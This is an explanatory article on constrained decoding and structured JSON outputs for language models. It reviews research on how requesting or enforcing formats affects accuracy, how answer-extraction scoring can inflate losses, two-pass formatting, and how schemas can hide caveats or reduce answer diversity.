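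The formula for step 4 is:

*q*(*v*) = *p*(*v*) × *m*(*v*) ÷ *Z*

Here *p*(*v*) is the model's probability for token *v*, and *m*(*v*) is 1 if the format allows the token and 0 if it doesn't. *Z* is the total probability of the allowed tokens.

Suppose the format allows only one letter from A to D, the correct answer is B, and the model gives some probability to three tokens. The total probability of the allowed tokens is *Z* = 0.24 + 0.06 = 0.30.

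| Token | Model's probability | Allowed? | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.70 | No | 0 |
| "B" | 0.24 | Yes | 0.24 ÷ 0.30 = 0.80 |
| "A" | 0.06 | Yes | 0.06 ÷ 0.30 = 0.20 |

B is four times as likely as A before and after masking. After the software picks a letter, the mask allows only the end of the reply, so the model cannot add an explanation.

With longer answers, masking can change how likely the valid answers are relative to each other. Suppose a format allows only "Paris" and "New York", and the model gives "Paris" and "New" a probability of 0.5 each as the first token. After "New", it gives "Delhi" 0.9 and "York" 0.1. Without a mask, the model would write "Paris" ten times as often as "New York". With a mask, the two are equally likely, because "York" is the only token allowed after "New". *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) explains that avoiding this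 distortion would require knowing, at each step, how likely the model is to finish with a valid answer. The exact calculation is impractical, so researchers have developed approximations.

The guarantee covers only the form of the reply. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) notes that its masks do not guarantee that a program is correct or that the model finishes writing it. A reply that reaches its token limit can stop in the middle of a JSON object. Extra text can also appear inside the object. If the "answer" field accepts any string, `{"answer": "Sure! It's B."}` is valid. A field that accepts only the four answer letters would prevent this.

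The schema's wording can also affect the answer. The model writes each field's name before its value, so the name becomes part of the text that the value is based on, as *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) points out. Field order matters for the same reason. If "answer" comes before "reason", the model has to choose an answer before it writes any reasoning.

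Constrained decoding also takes computing time. In tests on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, it slowed generation by a factor of 1.05 to 1.27. Verma had expected a factor of at least 2.

### Whether formats make models less accurate

Anthropic introduced structured outputs in *Claude Developer Platform の構造化出力* (2025), promising a guaranteed structure with no effect on the model's performance. Researchers had already reported in 2024 that strict formats made models worse at reasoning, and many blamed constrained decoding.

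In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. They tested ten models with JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX on competition mathematics, graduate science questions and logic puzzles. The format tax is a model's accuracy when it answers freely minus its accuracy when it has to use a format. They counted correct answers even if the reply broke the format.

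The table shows average accuracy across the three tasks, with the models' separate reasoning mode turned off. The first six models have downloadable weights, and the last four are commercial.

| Model | Free answer | Change when asked for a format | Change when the format was also enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
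| OLMo 3 7B | 67.7% | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 42.9% | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2% | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5-nano | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 |

All six open models lost accuracy when asked for a format, but the three newer commercial models did not. Enforcement was available only for JSON on Claude and Grok. The result for Claude Haiku 4.5 is consistent with Anthropic's promise, although it covers only one model and three tasks.

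GPT-5.4-nano did well with enforced JSON but badly with the other enforced formats. On mathematics with enforced XML, its accuracy fell by 59.4 points. It often put a placeholder such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" in the answer field, so those replies had the right structure but no answer.

For the open models, the researchers tested all 72 combinations of model, task and format and found a statistically significant effect in 39. In 36 of those, asking for the format was enough to produce the effect, and in the other 3 it appeared only when they enforced the format. On average, asking lowered scores by 3.9 points and enforcement lowered them by another 1.6, so the request accounted for about 70 percent of the loss.

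Enforcement raised the share of replies with a valid format from 55.7 to 92.2 percent, while accuracy went from 57.3 to 55.7 percent. Free answers scored 61.5 percent.

A format request may reduce accuracy by making the model write out less of its reasoning. The formatted reply was shorter than the free one in 71 percent of the comparisons, and the median difference across all comparisons was 162 tokens. Correct answers most often became wrong when the format made the reply much shorter or much longer. Lee and colleagues sampled only one reply per question, with some randomness, so some answers would have changed even without a new format. But the loss on the reasoning tasks nearly disappeared when the models could reason in a separate block first, which supports the idea that writing out less reasoning lowers accuracy.

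### How extraction inflated the loss

Lee and colleagues first extracted the mathematics answers with rules and compared them with the references, which gave an average accuracy loss of 10.1 points. When they had GPT-5.4-nano judge whether each answer was equivalent to the reference, the loss fell to 6.6 points. About a third of the apparent loss therefore came from the scoring.

The rules had rejected "10%" when the reference was "10", and "x = 3, x = 5, x = 7" when the reference was "3,5,7". They failed more often on some formats than others. The table shows the share of replies that the rules marked wrong but the judge marked right, for all ten models without enforcement.

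| Format | Marked wrong by the rules, right by the judge |
|---|---|
| Free answer | 3.3% |
| JSON | 4.4% |
| XML | 4.9% |
| LaTeX | 5.8% |
| Markdown | 10.5% |

The rules missed 10.5 percent of answers in Markdown, which made the format appear to lower scores by about 7 points more than it did. If they had missed 3.3 percent in every format, the errors would mostly have cancelled out in the comparison. The opposite error, an answer that only the rules accepted, occurred in about 0.1 percent of replies in every format.

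The judge was also one of the tested models, but comparing two expressions is much easier than solving the problem. The losses on the logic puzzles do not depend on the judge, because those answers were letters that the rules could extract reliably. The evidence from the science questions is weaker, with a significant effect in only 7 of 48 comparisons.

Earlier studies that used a single set of extraction rules to compare free and structured answers may have overstated the loss in the same way. Researchers can check this by having people grade a sample of rejected answers from each format.

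### A proof that constraints need not hurt

Nguyen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, constrained decoding cannot make a correct answer less likely. Let *Y* be the correct answer written as a string of tokens. At each step along that string, the allowed tokens have a total probability *Z*ₜ, which is at most 1. The probability of the correct answer under the constraint is:

P(*Y* with the constraint) = P(*Y* without it) ÷ (*Z*₁ × *Z*₂ × … × *Z*ₜ)

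Dividing a probability by a number no greater than 1 can't make it smaller. In the example with three tokens, the probability of "B" rises from 0.24 to 0.24 ÷ 0.30 = 0.80.

The proof needs three assumptions, and each can fail in practice.

- **The prompt is the same.** The proof compares masked and unmasked replies to one prompt. It does not cover the loss that comes from asking for JSON in the first place.
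- **The reasoning is the same.** The constraint must apply only to the final answer. If it applies from the first token, it can change the reasoning, and the paper accepts that the effect could then go either way.
- **The format allows the correct answer.** A field that accepts only whole numbers rules out 2.5.

The proof also counts an answer as correct only if it has the required form. Suppose that, in the same example, every reply starting with "Sure" gives the right letter. A person who accepts any correct reply would mark 70 + 24 = 94 percent of the unconstrained replies right, but only 80 percent of the constrained ones. A strict program would mark 24 percent of the unconstrained replies right and 80 percent of the constrained ones. The constraint therefore raises the score by 56 points under the strict rule and lowers it by 14 under the lenient one. This doesn't contradict the proof,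 which uses the strict rule.

The experiments also used strict scoring, counting JSON inside a code fence as a failure because the schema did not allow a fence. The researchers distinguish a format constraint, which enforces only the structure, from a validity constraint, which also rules out impossible answers. On the task with four names, the validity constraint required exactly four letters. The table shows accuracy when the whole reply had to be JSON and when the model reasoned freely before a short JSON answer.

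| Model | JSON throughout: no constraint | Format | Format and validity | Free reasoning, then JSON: no constraint | Format | Format and validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 1.8% | 2.0% | 53.6% | 53.6% | 71.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 35.8% | 43.8% | 42.5% | 42.6% | 56.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.6% | 75.6% | 79.6% | 72.0% | 72.0% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 23.1% | 86.7% | 88.9% | 87.6% | 87.6% | 92.8% |

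The format constraint raised Qwen3.5-9B's score by 63.6 points when the whole reply had to be JSON. Much of this gain may come from replies that were correct without the constraint but had a code fence or an explanation around them. When the models reasoned freely first, the constraint made almost no difference to any of the four models' scores.

The validity constraint raised scores by up to 17.4 points. In one reply, the model listed the letters o, y, a and a but answered "oya". The constraint corrected this mistake to "oyaa" because the format required four letters. In another, it removed the spaces from "H E N E", which an ordinary clean-up rule could also have done.

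Blocking invalid answers is useful in a product if the developer knows what invalid answers look like, but in a benchmark it gives the model a hint. For example, a model forced to produce exactly four letters gets help counting them, so its score isn't comparable with an unconstrained model's.

A third kind of constraint forces the reasoning to begin in a certain way. Making models start with "Let's think step by step" usually helped on mathematics, but it lowered Qwen3.5-4B's score on a set of competition problems by 6.6 points.

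### Valid output with a wrong answer

Ray tested three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone or laptop, using short questions on arithmetic, logic and similar tasks. The table compares requesting JSON in the prompt with using a schema that had room for only the answer.

| Measure | JSON requested | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that match the schema | 61.5% | 100.0% |
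| Correct answers | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Correct answers that software could use | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Replies that match the schema but are wrong | 49.5% | 88.9% |

Enforcement lowered accuracy by 8.7 points, but the number of usable correct answers hardly changed, because many correct answers to the plain request were in broken JSON. The greater harm to a product is that more of the errors go undetected. Software can recognize a reply it can't parse and try again, but it will accept a wrong answer that matches the schema.

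In the calendar test, enforcing the schema lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy from 91.5 to 48.0 percent, although every reply matched the schema both with and without enforcement. Almost all the failures were wrong meeting lengths. In one case, the user asked for 30 minutes and the model entered 180.

The schema allowed 30, so the mask did not block the right value, and the cause remains unclear. If every unconstrained reply already matched the schema, a mask that blocked only invalid replies should have changed little. The decoding software may have imposed a different field order or spacing, which would change the text before the number. Ray also found that one model's accuracy depended on which of two decoding programs ran it. The 43.5-point loss may reflect the software as much as constrained decoding in general.

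Constraints do not hurt every small model. SmolLM2-1.7B's accuracy rose under the schema, because it did badly when asked for JSON in the prompt.

### Where the papers agree and differ

The three papers agree that a valid format is not evidence of a correct answer, and that models usually do better if they reason before they have to follow a format. The papers disagree about how much harm enforcing the format adds. Lee and colleagues found a small average loss, Nguyen and colleagues found gains, and Ray found large losses.

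The papers disagree partly because they scored answers differently. Nguyen and colleagues gave no credit for correct answers in the wrong format, so enforcement could raise scores just by removing a code fence. Lee and colleagues gave credit for correct answers in any format, which ruled out such gains. Ray found a loss of 8.7 points or 1 point, depending on which answers counted. The papers also differed in the room they gave for reasoning, since Ray's main schema had only an answer field, whereas the other two papers' JSON formats included a field for reasoning.

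Scoring cannot explain all the differences between models. Verma concluded that the loss comes from the decoder and not the request, the opposite of what Lee and colleagues concluded. The table shows accuracy on 200 GSM8K problems, averaged over five runs.

| Model | Free answer | Asked for JSON | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% |
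| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% |

Verma's conclusion rests mainly on Llama's 25.3-point drop. If Llama usually wrote an explanation before the JSON object, the mask would have blocked it, and the drop would fit the other papers' findings about reasoning. Asking for JSON raised the other two models' scores, perhaps partly because a program can find an answer more easily in a named field.

Other tests also show large differences between models. In *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026), constraints raised one weak model's accuracy from 0 to 75 percent but lowered the first-attempt accuracy of Hermes-4-405B, a very large model, from 92.5 to 35.0 percent. A developer can't predict the effect from a model's size and should test the model, schema and software they plan to use with and without constraints.

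### Answering first and formatting afterwards

In two-pass formatting, the model first answers a prompt that does not mention a format. A second call then asks a model to put that answer into the required structure. The second call can use constrained decoding without restricting the reasoning.

Lee and colleagues compared this two-pass method with asking for the format in a single call. Two passes significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and lowered it in 2, with an average gain of 6.8 points. Turning on a model's reasoning mode gave a larger average gain, 9.2 points, but significantly lowered accuracy in 11 comparisons.

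A second pass can change an answer as well as reformat it. On the science questions, OLMo 3.1 32B scored about 8 points higher after two passes than with its free-form answers. The second call may have re-solved some questions, or it may have recovered answers that the extractor had missed. An evaluator who wants to measure the first answer should check that the second call does not correct wrong answers.

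The second call also takes time and roughly doubles the number of tokens. A more efficient method lets the model reason freely and then turns on the constraint for a short JSON answer in the same reply. Nguyen and colleagues found that this added fewer than 15 tokens and was the most accurate of their three methods for most models on GSM8K.

Small models also gained a lot from waiting to format their answers. In a smaller test of four models, Ray measured 26.8 percent accuracy with an answer-only schema, 36.5 percent with a schema that had room for a short explanation, and 40.7 percent when the model solved the problem before any formatting. All replies in the last condition matched the schema.

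Writing may also benefit from a separate formatting step. When Lee and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B for an essay or similar text in LaTeX, a judge's quality score fell by 13.7 points. It still fell by 10.1 points when they removed the markup before judging, so the LaTeX commands alone don't explain the drop. When the model wrote the text first and formatted it in a second pass, the score fell by 6.1 points with the markup and 2.5 without it.

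### What a format cannot fix

Even when a schema requires an answer, the model may refuse or not be allowed to give one. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a safety filter can stop a reply partway through, and the API then reports "refusal" as the reason. Software that reads only the text might find an incomplete JSON object and record a formatting error. It should check the reported reason first and, if that is "refusal", count the reply as a refusal.

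Developers often use schemas for tool calls, where the model must also choose which function to call. Verma gave models requests that none of the available functions could handle. Qwen3-8B correctly made no call in 91.5 percent of cases, but Mistral-7B did so in only 46.0 percent. A format that always requires a call would make a correct response to these requests impossible. Enforcing the structure also does little to help the model choose the right function. It raised the share of Qwen3-8B's calls with a valid format from 84.5 to 100 percent, but the share of correct calls rose only from 52.0 to 57.5 percent.

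Constrained decoding can block caveats that the reader needs. If the format requires five countries that border Portugal, the model cannot explain that there is only one. It also cannot warn that a command is dangerous if the only field is for the command.

**Ambiguous questions.** If a user asks what time it is in Tokyo when it is 3 pm "here", a field that accepts only a time forces the model to guess the user's location, and the guess looks as reliable as any other answer.

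Developers can reduce these problems by adding an optional note and a status field with values such as "answered", "declined" and "needs clarification". The note again gives the model a place to put unrequested content, so developers may want to limit its length. Field names also matter, because a required field called "warning" would probably lead the model to write a warning whether or not the user needed one.

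### Whether a format hides ordinary behaviour

The main objection to strict formats in evaluation is that they remove behaviour that users would see. If every model must return one letter from A to D, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GLM-4.5 will appear equally concise, although they are at opposite ends of the YapBench ranking.

The required format can also change which answer a model gives. Parikh (2026), in *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, asked 44 models questions with many equally good answers, such as to name a tree, a cheese or any word. Each model answered each question four times in plain text, with an instruction to use only one word, and four times in JSON. When asked for any word, the models gave "serendipity" in 41 percent of plain-text replies and 64 percent of JSON replies. The number of different words fell from 52 in plain text to 36 in JSON.

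Individual models changed more. When asked for a colour in a follow-up with 20 replies per format, Claude Fable 5 never answered "cerulean" in plain text but always did in JSON. As in *The Format Tax*, asking for the format had more effect than enforcing it. Across 36 models, a measure of how unusual the answers were fell from 1.79 to 1.56 bits when Parikh asked for JSON, and was only slightly lower, at 1.53, when the software enforced it. The test used one wording for each format, so other wordings might have different effects.

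The objection is strong for a benchmark meant to describe a chat assistant, particularly if the benchmark covers opinions, recommendations or style. It is weaker for questions with one correct answer, where less variety does no harm. It hardly applies when the model will work inside other software, because the model would normally produce JSON there and testing it with chat replies would be misleading.

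An evaluator who needs to know about both uses can ask the model the same questions with and without the format. The unconstrained replies show how much text the model adds, and the constrained replies show what software would receive. Questions the model answers correctly in only one condition show where the format changed the result.
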